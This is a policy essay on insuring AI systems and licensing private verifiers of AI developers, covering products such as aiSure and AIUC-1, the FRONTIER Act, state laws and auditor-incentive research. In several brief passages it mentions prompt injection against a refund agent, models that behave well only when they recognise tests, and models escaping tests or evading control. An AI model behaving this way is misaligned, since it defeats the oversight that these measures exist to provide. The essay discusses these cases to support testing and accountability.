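Joe Lam, the Verisk executive, offers a reasonable defence of exclusions, arguing that an underwriter who cannot exclude a risk might refuse the whole policy. A retailer might prefer a policy that excludes its AI refund agent to having no insurance when a shopper slips on a wet floor. This example supports a narrow exclusion more than a broad one, because the slip has nothing to do with the agent.

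### Who sells AI cover?

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold AI cover under the name aiSure since 2018. It backs the performance guarantees that companies selling AI products give their customers. If a company guarantees that its software will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent refunds and it catches only 91 per cent, Munich Re covers the compensation the company owes its customers. Nobody has to prove in court that the company was careless, but the two sides need a reliable way to count the frauds the software missed.

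Most newer products instead cover liability, meaning claims that others make against the policyholder. Several come from *managing general agents*, firms that design and sell policies while a larger insurer bears the losses. Many of those insurers operate at Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of investors, called syndicates, share risks.

| Seller | What the cover is for | Public limit | Basis for accepting customers |
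|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | AI that falls below a guaranteed level of accuracy, or discriminates | Set for each guarantee | Agreed thresholds, then regular reports |
| Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Errors by a model; failures of an AI agent | $25 million | Its own evaluations, more than 500 so far |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Invented answers, copyright infringement and leaked data | $50 million | An audit and thousands of simulated attacks |
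| Testudo, backed by Lloyd's insurers | AI liability at medium-sized companies | None found | Data on AI lawsuits |
| Apollo's "ibott" syndicate at Lloyd's | Harm by autonomous systems, such as driverless cars | None found | Not public |

Both dollar limits come from Leung and colleagues, and most of the last column comes from *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership.

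Even affirmative cover can leave out the largest part of a loss. In 2024, criminals used a fake video of the finance chief of Arup, an engineering company, to trick an employee into transferring $25 million. The cyber insurer Coalition now offers deepfake cover that pays for the response to an attack, but whether the victim gets the stolen money back still depends on the wording of its crime policy.

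Technology companies can also add an AI clause to an ordinary policy for professional mistakes. Proeve says sellers price these policies by revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims, without examining the AI, much as Schwarcz and Wolff expected. He calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". Some of these products are sold as *surplus lines*, in a less regulated part of the American market where customers have weaker protection if their insurer fails.

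### AIUC-1

AIUC gives testing a larger role than most sellers of AI insurance do. A company first has its AI agent certified against AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC created, and can then buy insurance. AIUC launched the standard in 2025 with requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data privacy and harm to society, which it planned to revise every quarter. Auditors check the company's practices, and testers run the agent through thousands of simulated attacks and difficult requests. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first publicly named customer for the insurance.

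For the refund agent, a useful test would include forged supervisor's notes and hidden instructions in customers' emails. Quarterly revisions would let AIUC add a test for a new trick within months, much faster than most standards bodies. But two companies with the same certificate may then have passed different tests, so a buyer needs to check the date of each certificate.

AIUC both promotes the standard and sells the insurance that rewards companies for meeting it. A lenient standard would bring in more customers but should also lead to more claims. An insurer that bore all the losses would have a strong reason to be strict, but Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, carries the risk on AIUC's policies. AIUC's incentive to be strict therefore depends partly on how much of the losses its contract makes it share. Proeve objects that an evaluator's data are no longer independent if it is also the insurer.

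Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers take account of the standards a customer has passed, and that reinsurers consider making some of them a minimum condition of cover. Their lead author works for AIUC, so the same interest extends to this advice. The advice may still be right, since insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark became useful to people with no stake in fire insurance. AIUC could make its own standard easier to trust by letting rival insurers see the test results and compare them with later claims.

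### Many customers, few models

A faulty update from one of the three main model providers could affect thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says insurers could absorb one very large loss but cannot easily price a model provider's error that affects many customers at once.

Leung and colleagues compare a faulty update with a hurricane, which also causes many claims at once. Insurers can measure a hurricane's wind speed and have long records of past storms, but there is no agreed scale for a faulty update, and it may do damage for weeks before anyone recognises it. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers' customers.

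OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise to pay for some copyright claims against their business customers, but none of them will accept unlimited responsibility for everything built on its models. A business customer such as a retailer can keep a second model ready in case the first goes offline, but this doesn't help if the first gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

Investors could carry some of the risk through *catastrophe bonds*, which pay interest but lose value if a defined disaster occurs. Nobody has found a good way to define the disaster for AI. A six-hour outage might cost businesses very little, while a subtle fault with no outage might cost them billions. Leung and colleagues therefore expect insurers to begin with simpler measures, such as low limits or exclusions for failures at a model provider.

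### Why benchmarks are a poor guide to losses

AI companies publish many scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. In June 2026, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that current ways of evaluating models are not fit for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. When most good models score near the maximum, insurers cannot use the benchmark to tell a safer customer from a riskier one. Developers may also have trained their models on the benchmark questions, which raises scores without making the models more reliable at work.

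Benchmarks measure what a model is able to do, but insurers pay for losses caused by how it behaves. A model could answer every programming question correctly and still approve a refund because a customer claimed to be the manager. Benchmarks also do not show whether two models would fail in the same way on the same day. Gallagher Re adds that developers who aim for high scores on the same benchmarks may make their models more alike. An insurer that spread its customers across three model providers would then have less protection than it thought.

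Limited access to AI models makes their risks harder to assess. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability, so most independent evaluators could not test it. Gallagher Re concludes that insurers without good tests respond to the uncertainty by charging higher premiums or narrowing cover.

This criticism is strongest against general benchmarks run on a bare model, and weaker against tests of a particular agent with its real tools and spending limits, which is roughly what AIUC and Armilla offer. But Proeve points out that even with those tests, an underwriter has to know that agents with worse scores later cause more claims, and how large those claims are. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of this. Until one exists, a test score can help an insurer reject an obviously weak agent, but the insurer still has to partly guess the premium.

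### From $50 million to billions

Trout and colleagues, whose report appears on the website of the research institute GovAI, think insurers could offer individual companies AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030. Large companies usually buy such cover as a *tower*, in which each insurer agrees to pay one layer of a loss. If each layer were $50 million, AIUC's current maximum, a $1 billion tower would need 20 layers.

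The report's plan has eight parts and begins by gathering information that no single insurer has. Insurers would pool their incident records, governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents, and an anonymous reporting system would collect near misses, like the one NASA runs for aviation. Specialist firms would model disasters that start at a single model provider or with bad interactions among many agents. Standards bodies would write detailed tests for agents and accredit the auditors who run them.

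Insurers would agree on common definitions, so that "AI agent" meant the same thing in every layer of an insurance tower. Regulators could set a date for ending silent cover. Insurers would then test the systems they cover and keep monitoring them. After a major loss, they could require a technical report on the cause before settling the claim.

The parts of the plan are each sensible, but they depend on one another. Insurers need claims data to set good prices, and they get that data only by selling policies. Much of the work would also help competitors who had not paid for it, so the report recommends that the industry act together.

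The proposed billions in cover would also leave a large gap, because the report advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures at a model provider. A bank might therefore buy $1 billion of cover for its own agents' mistakes and still have none for a faulty update that hits every bank at once. For the most extreme disasters, the report proposes special institutions and government support. The 2030 target is a judgement about what is possible, and no insurer has committed to it.

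### What insurers have learned so far

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025. The figure comes from a report by Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI cover.

Doyle's remark about very limited claims can still be true. Patent and copyright disputes made up almost a quarter of the cases, and many of those challenge how developers build their models, so an ordinary retailer would rarely face one. Lawsuits also take years to settle, some companies have no relevant insurance, and an insurer may record an AI mistake simply as professional negligence.

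Data on actual losses are even scarcer. As of mid-2026, none of the affirmative products in the study by Leung and colleagues had a published record of how its claims developed. Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years. Munich Re has a longer record but does not publish losses for aiSure separately.

A follow-up study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven insurance items offered cover for models that gradually lose accuracy, but the researchers found no recorded incident of that kind. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. This suggests that insurers did not choose what to cover by counting incidents. It does not prove that they chose badly, because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

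The public record contains few, if any, AI hazards that an insurer identified first. The 55 threats came mainly from lists by security researchers. One list, published in March 2026, covered add-on "skills" that give agents new abilities. By May, no product in the study had updated its wording to deal with it. Armilla's evaluations and AIUC's simulations may have uncovered new flaws, but outsiders cannot learn from them if the results stay private.

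Insurers and their brokers have contributed most by asking how many customers would suffer a loss at once. A developer testing its own model has little reason to ask this. A retailer cannot see how many other shops depend on the same provider, but an insurer with good records can count them. So far, insurers and brokers have produced more warnings and exclusions than measurements of this risk.

Insurers also have reason to avoid inspecting their customers' systems too closely. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, explains that if an insurer finds a weakness in a customer's network and does nothing about it, the customer may later hold the insurer responsible. Customers fear that an insurer will use their internal records against them in a dispute over a claim. Proeve would put an independent rating body between insurers and customers. Leung and colleagues suggest that regulators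 collect claims data from all insurers. This would at least show which AI losses insurers have already paid for.

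## How would government-licensed private verifiers work, and would they stay independent?

Insurers rarely examine the models behind their customers' AI agents, and the outside evaluators who do examine models need the developers' permission. A licensed verifier would be a private firm that a government has approved to assess AI companies, and under some proposals the companies would have to give it access. American bills call such a firm an independent verification organisation (IVO). The assessed company would usually choose and pay the firm, so the main worry is that verifiers would learn to be lenient.

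### Regulatory markets

The best-known version of the idea is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which argues that governments cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough. Industry standards bodies have the expertise, but most of their engineers work for the companies that will use the standards. Those engineers end up deciding questions of value, such as what counts as unfair treatment of a job applicant. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

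Under this proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each company must hire one of them and can later switch to another. The regulators choose their own methods and compete on cost and efficiency. They should not be able to compete by being lax, because a regulator whose clients miss the government's target can lose its licence.

Suppose the government rules that refund agents may pay no more than one forged claim in 500. One private regulator might send each client's agent thousands of fake claims, while another might monitor the client's payment records for suspicious refunds. A retailer would hire whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. The government would then check a sample of refunds from each regulator's clients.

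Hadfield and Clark also imagine seven regulators of facial recognition software. Three check the data used to train it, three run statistical tests on its results, and one asks panels of people to judge test cases, much like a jury. Each country would license the regulators it trusts, so a company could enter several countries by using one regulator they all license. This would test a variety of methods, but each company would normally hire only one regulator. If that regulator's method missed a hazard, the hazard could go unnoticed even if a rival's method would have caught it.

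Judging regulators by outcomes works well for forged refunds, which are common, but poorly for disasters. Suppose that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year under a careful regulator, and a 1 in 100 chance under a lax one. If each regulator has five clients for ten years, the probability that none of its clients causes a disaster is

careful: 0.999^50 ≈ 95%

lax: 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

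After a decade, the government would more likely than not be looking at two perfect records.

Hadfield and Clark would instead have a group of government experts judge the testers' methods when the risk is that AI helps someone make a biological weapon. The experts would judge whether a tester's work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not make such weapons easier to produce, and they would decide what counts as high confidence. That is sensible, but the government would still need people who understand the technology.

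A market also needs enough customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Only a few more companies than that build frontier AI.

### A shield from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private bodies. These bodies would publish safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit each developer once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from *tort* claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when somebody else caused harm by misusing their models. For example, if a fraudster used a certified developer's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could not sue the developer.

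A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. The commission would also audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations. Ball does not intend to protect developers from the consequences of their own accidents, such as a model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers. By that reasoning, Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in.

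Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. A phone company does not compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone, and Ball thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make AI developers pay for every misuse of general intelligence. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who by most estimates receive only about half of the money paid out. A private body could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might violate competition law by exchanging it directly. This could help when several companies' models share a flaw.

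The law professor Gabriel Weil objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) that the shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield. Suppose a $5 million filter would prevent $50 million of fraud, but the private body's standard does not mention such filters. A developer that expected to pay for even a fifth of the fraud would install the filter, but a certified developer would have no financial reason to. The private body could reduce this problem by updating its standard quickly, but it would first have to learn that the filter existed.

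### The FRONTIER Act

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would make verification compulsory for the biggest American developers. It would sort developers into three groups, each with all the duties of the group before it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
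| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

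Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but has found gaps in these definitions. A start-up that spent $12 billion on a powerful model before selling anything would not count as large or very large, because it would have no revenue. The government could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

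The IVO would assess only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The IVO would not assess problems such as biased hiring tools or mistaken refunds.

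Within that remit, the IVO would have to make a partly political judgement. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 per cent chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. A second IVO that puts the chance at 3 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $30 billion and fail it. No test could reliably tell 1 per cent from 3 per cent. The definition also lets large benefits to a developer's customers justify a risk to people who never use AI, which is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make. The Commerce Department could narrow the verifiers' discretion when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

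### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry.

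A verifier would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if it stopped being independent. It would also lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. For example, if models recognised most of a verifier's tests and behaved well only during them, the verifier would need new tests even if it had run the old ones perfectly.

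A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their concerns in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of to protect their licences.

### Access and reports

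The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a legal right to the access that evaluators such as METR now have to negotiate. A very large developer would have to give verifiers unredacted records and access to its systems and staff on request. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to report any important limit on what it saw. The developer's duty to provide access would cover models used only inside the company, which matters because such models were involved in both the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins.

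At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide a bad result or ask for changes first. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would then have up to a week to say whether the plan was good enough. By 31 March, the developer would have to send its response to the government and publish a redacted version of the report. A developer that missed a deadline could face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

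Because AI can change a lot in six months, the bill also requires supplementary reports. If the verifier decides that new information has invalidated an earlier conclusion, it has seven days to report this. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model. Like the deadlines for reporting incidents, these start only once somebody has recognised the problem. A verifier that looked at a new model only when preparing its six-monthly report could therefore overlook a danger for months and still meet every deadline.

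The system would also take a long time to start. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If it then took three months to license the first verifier with room for clients, developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire one.

Congress has not moved quickly so far. According to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, it went to two House committees the same day, and no further action had been recorded by early September. The bill has won over some critics, however. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called an earlier draft "net-negative as written", described this one as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

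### State laws and the White House accord

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check whether companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. A policy institute will evaluate the results. Weil reports that certification would help a company in court but not completely shield it from liability. Because the pilot covers existing laws, it could address everyday problems that the federal bill leaves out, such as the misuse of customers' data.

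California's SB 813 was closer to Ball's proposal, and Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, backed it. The state's attorney general would have accredited private organisations, and developers that met those organisations' standards would have earned protection from tort claims. The bill failed in 2026, though Weil expects similar bills in future. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

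Illinois has instead made audits compulsory. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the state's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. King says the federal FRONTIER Act would override new state rules on auditing frontier models for catastrophic risk, so it could limit how far other states can follow Illinois.

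The federal government currently relies on companies' promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

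Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

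The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they might check. They could spend that time learning how the company works, or they could help write the standards, but they would then be auditing their own advice. There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December.

### The credit-rating problem

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could take its business to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

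Weil fears that AI developers would shop for verifiers in the same way. Developers have a reason to look for the most lenient verifier, and verifiers have a reason to be lenient if they depend on repeat business. Competition would then lower standards instead of producing the better methods that Hadfield and Clark expect from it.

Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but they emphasise that the law protected the agencies from liability for mistaken ratings and that no government body formally oversaw them. They also point to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed once in 2018 and again in 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration oversaw Boeing, but Congress had not given it enough money to do so properly. Hadfield and Clark propose a well-funded government body that would check verifiers' results and revoke the licences of lax ones. Rival verifiers might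 help by exposing one another's cheating. King similarly argues that the threat of losing a licence and the value of a good reputation would keep verifiers rigorous.

How well the threat works depends partly on the number of clients. Suppose that a verifier makes $2 million a year from each of three clients, and that failing one of them carries a 40 per cent chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs it an expected

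40% × $2 million = $800,000 a year

If it passes the client anyway and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all $6 million. Honesty pays only if the chance of getting caught is above

$800,000 / $6 million ≈ 13%

With ten clients, the licence would be worth $20 million a year and the threshold would fall to 4 per cent. Frontier AI is a small market, so the government would have to catch lax verifiers fairly often. It could not rely on disasters to expose them, because most would never have one.

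Weil replies that licensing brings back the problem it was meant to solve. To recognise a lax verifier, the government needs experts who can challenge the verifier's technical judgements and are independent enough to resist powerful companies. A government with such experts would need private verifiers much less. Weil would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever approved a risk would pay if the approval was wrong.

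Hadfield and Clark argue that overseeing five or ten regulators is easier than overseeing a thousand companies. This argument is strong for regulating refund agents but weak for frontier AI, where there might be as many verifiers as very large developers. Still, checking work usually takes fewer people than doing it. A government with ten good specialists could not continuously assess six developers, but it could repeat a few tests from each verifier's report and see whether the results matched.

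The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers more like rating agencies by protecting them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Without some protection, few firms might take the job, and a verifier with $10 million could not pay for a $1 billion disaster anyway. But the risk of losing that $10 million would still encourage it to be careful, and the bill would remove most of that incentive.

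### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep such auditors honest comes from Gujarat, India, where many polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the others in the old one.

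The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate its readings had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. The auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to honest firms joining the new system.

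In response, the plants cut their average emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The reduction was modest, but it shows that better audits changed the plants' behaviour as well as the contents of the reports.

The experiment strongly supports Weil's view that an auditor's honesty depends on who hires and pays it. It also weakens Weil's claim that a government able to police verifiers would hardly need them, because the regulator in Gujarat improved the audits by rechecking only a sample. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Assigning auditors at random, for example, might achieve little without the rechecks.

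Central payment would be easy to copy for AI. Suppose verification costs $5 million a year for each very large developer. The smallest company that could meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold earns about $1.7 billion a year, so a levy to cover the cost would take about 0.3 per cent of its revenue.

Random assignment would be harder, because there may be only a few qualified verifiers. A new verifier also needs time to understand a company, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. Randomly assigning a verifier for, say, three years would preserve more of what a verifier learns than choosing a new one every six months.

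Repeating the measurements is the hardest part to copy. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, and a second verifier could rerun the refund agent's test with the same 300 forged notes and compare the results. But two verifiers could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Rechecks could therefore expose invented or careless test results more easily than overly generous judgements.

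### How should a verifier be rewarded?

Governments could also pay verifiers according to what they find, but some payment schemes would backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory to model this, with companies and regulators gradually adopting the strategies that have earned more. The paper compares *bounty incentives*, which reward a regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, with *vigilant incentives*, which reward it unless the government discovers that it missed something it should have caught.

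Bounties fail because companies adjust to their verifier. Suppose that thorough verification costs $2 million a year more than careless verification, and that a bounty is worth $5 million. Companies with a thorough verifier learn that they will get caught, so they behave safely, and their verifier earns no bounties to cover the extra $2 million. Companies with a careless verifier cut corners. That verifier catches nobody, so it earns no bounties either, but it has no extra costs to cover. Over time, the thorough verifiers give up or go bankrupt.

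Now suppose that the government pays every verifier $5 million a year and withholds the money from any that missed a danger it should have found. The thorough verifier keeps $3 million after its extra costs. If the government discovers the careless verifier's failure with probability p, that verifier expects to keep

(1 − p) × $5 million

A verifier earns more by being thorough if p is above 40 per cent. A payment of $20 million would lower that threshold to 10 per cent, so a government that cannot check much could partly make up for it by paying more. It would still need some checks, because if p is zero, a careless verifier does better however large the payment.

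The phrase "should have" matters because regulators would have less reason to invest in better tests if they lost their reward for missing dangers that nobody could have detected. The FRONTIER Act lets a verifier keep its licence if it spotted the problem and the developer ignored it, but it has no clear exception for a problem that the best available methods would have missed.

### Which safeguards each measure adopts

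| Measure | Is it compulsory? | Safeguards for independence |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | Proof of independence; disclosure of funding; conflict-of-interest rules; loss of licence; extra assessments if the government orders them |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audits (bill) | Yes, for large developers | No financial interest in each other; no payment that depends on the result |
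| Connecticut's pilot (law) | No; certification helps in court | State approval of verifiers; outside evaluation of the pilot |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | No; certification would have brought a liability shield | Accreditation by the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 (law) | Yes, from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| White House accord | No | A review by an independent board committee |

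As far as is known, none of these measures assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", in King's words. The ban on payments that depend on the result explicitly covers only the yearly compliance audits. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department, so Congress would vote before anyone knew how strict they would be.

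The bill includes something close to Gujarat's repeated measurements. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings or check whether a developer had made the recommended fixes. If the government used this power only after an incident, a lax verifier could go years without a check. Repeating a random tenth of each verifier's tests every year would make catching lax verifiers depend much less on an incident happening first.

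The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would also report every year on how many verifiers there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. The report could usefully include how often developers changed verifier after a bad assessment. If most did, and their new verifiers were consistently more lenient, Congress would have early evidence of the race to leniency that Weil predicts.

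## Would compulsory liability insurance produce better risk assessment?

Weil's alternative to licensed verifiers is to make AI developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at stake would assess them. Weil's argument runs as follows:

1. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays for its mistake in claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer. Insurers therefore have a strong incentive to assess risk accurately.
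2. Developers will not buy enough cover voluntarily, because they gain little by insuring against damages they could never pay anyway.
3. The law should therefore require them to buy it.

There is a strong argument that judgment-proof developers will buy too little cover, but a weaker one that making cover compulsory would lead to more accurate risk assessment. Insurers can also avoid losses by excluding the worst risks, charging everyone more or hiring better lawyers, and cyber insurers relied on such methods for years. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not sufficient, and wants developers to bear part of each loss and insurers to hold enough capital for the risks they cover.

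Under this proposal, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and treated customers properly. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a verifier, or pay an independent firm that answered to the insurer instead of the developer. Each policy would last a year and cover all of a developer's operations. A new frontier training run, a release of downloadable weights, or abilities beyond those already evaluated would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would charge more for models that are hard to evaluate, so developers could save money by being more open.

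### What a $10 billion policy would cover

Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and the developer has another $40 billion that a court could seize. For simplicity, the policy has no deductible and pays out before the developer does.

| Harm | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Victims and taxpayers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
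| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $40 billion | $950 billion |

An insurer whose cover is capped at $10 billion pays for each dollar of harm up to that amount and nothing beyond it. It therefore has no financial reason to find out whether a model could cause $10 billion of harm or $1 trillion.

The insurer still has a reason to estimate how likely such a disaster is, but a weak one relative to the harm. If the chance of the $1 trillion harm is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, of which the insurer bears $10 million. A safeguard that halved the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but it would save the insurer only $5 million and the developer $20 million. If it cost $100 million a year, neither would want to pay for it.

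Weil concedes that the claim about accurate assessment fails for such tail risks, and writes that an insurer would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". That slightly overstates the point, since few auditors could lose $10 billion, but the premium would still reflect only a hundredth of a $1 trillion harm. A harm of that size is not absurd, as Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

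Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure would let outsiders see, for example, that one insurer put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100. Liability could deter an insurer from hiding a failed test, but it would be much harder to prove that an estimate of 1 in 1,000 was false, even after a disaster. The insurer might also have no money left after a disaster, so it would have to be penalised earlier, when somebody found the hidden test.

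The need for public oversight weakens Weil's case against verifiers. He argues that a government able to police verifiers would hardly need them, whereas it could oversee insurers without judging which models are safe. This is plausible for a $1 billion harm, but someone in government would still have to judge the trillion-dollar risks. Compulsory insurance would reduce the government's expert work without removing the most difficult part.

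Weil also argues that pricing ordinary risks properly would reduce extreme ones, because many precautions help with both. The Hugging Face break-in supports this for containment and monitoring, since a model that escapes from a test could do minor or enormous damage. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks dangerous questions about pathogens would prevent few ordinary insurance claims, so an insurer would save little by demanding it.

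### Trout's narrower mandate

Weil's requirement targets harms that private insurers can afford to pay for. Trout would instead require cover for specific catastrophes that insurers normally exclude, and warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve very little.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
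| Which harms | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only independent insurers with high ratings for financial strength |

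Trout expects the broad mandate to attract several insurers, but expects them to investigate little. They would compete to sell small policies, and would learn about the risk by waiting for claims. Because their exposure would be spread over many customers, they would spend little on examining each one. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Insurers would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The broad mandate's one benefit is that insurers would probably replace silent cover with clear exclusions and separate AI policies.

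The largest developers could avoid outside scrutiny by using a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. If a captive pays a $1 billion claim, the corporate group is still $1 billion poorer. The captive also answers to executives who may be overconfident or racing a competitor, so it is unlikely to restrain them. Trout would therefore not count captive insurance towards the mandate.

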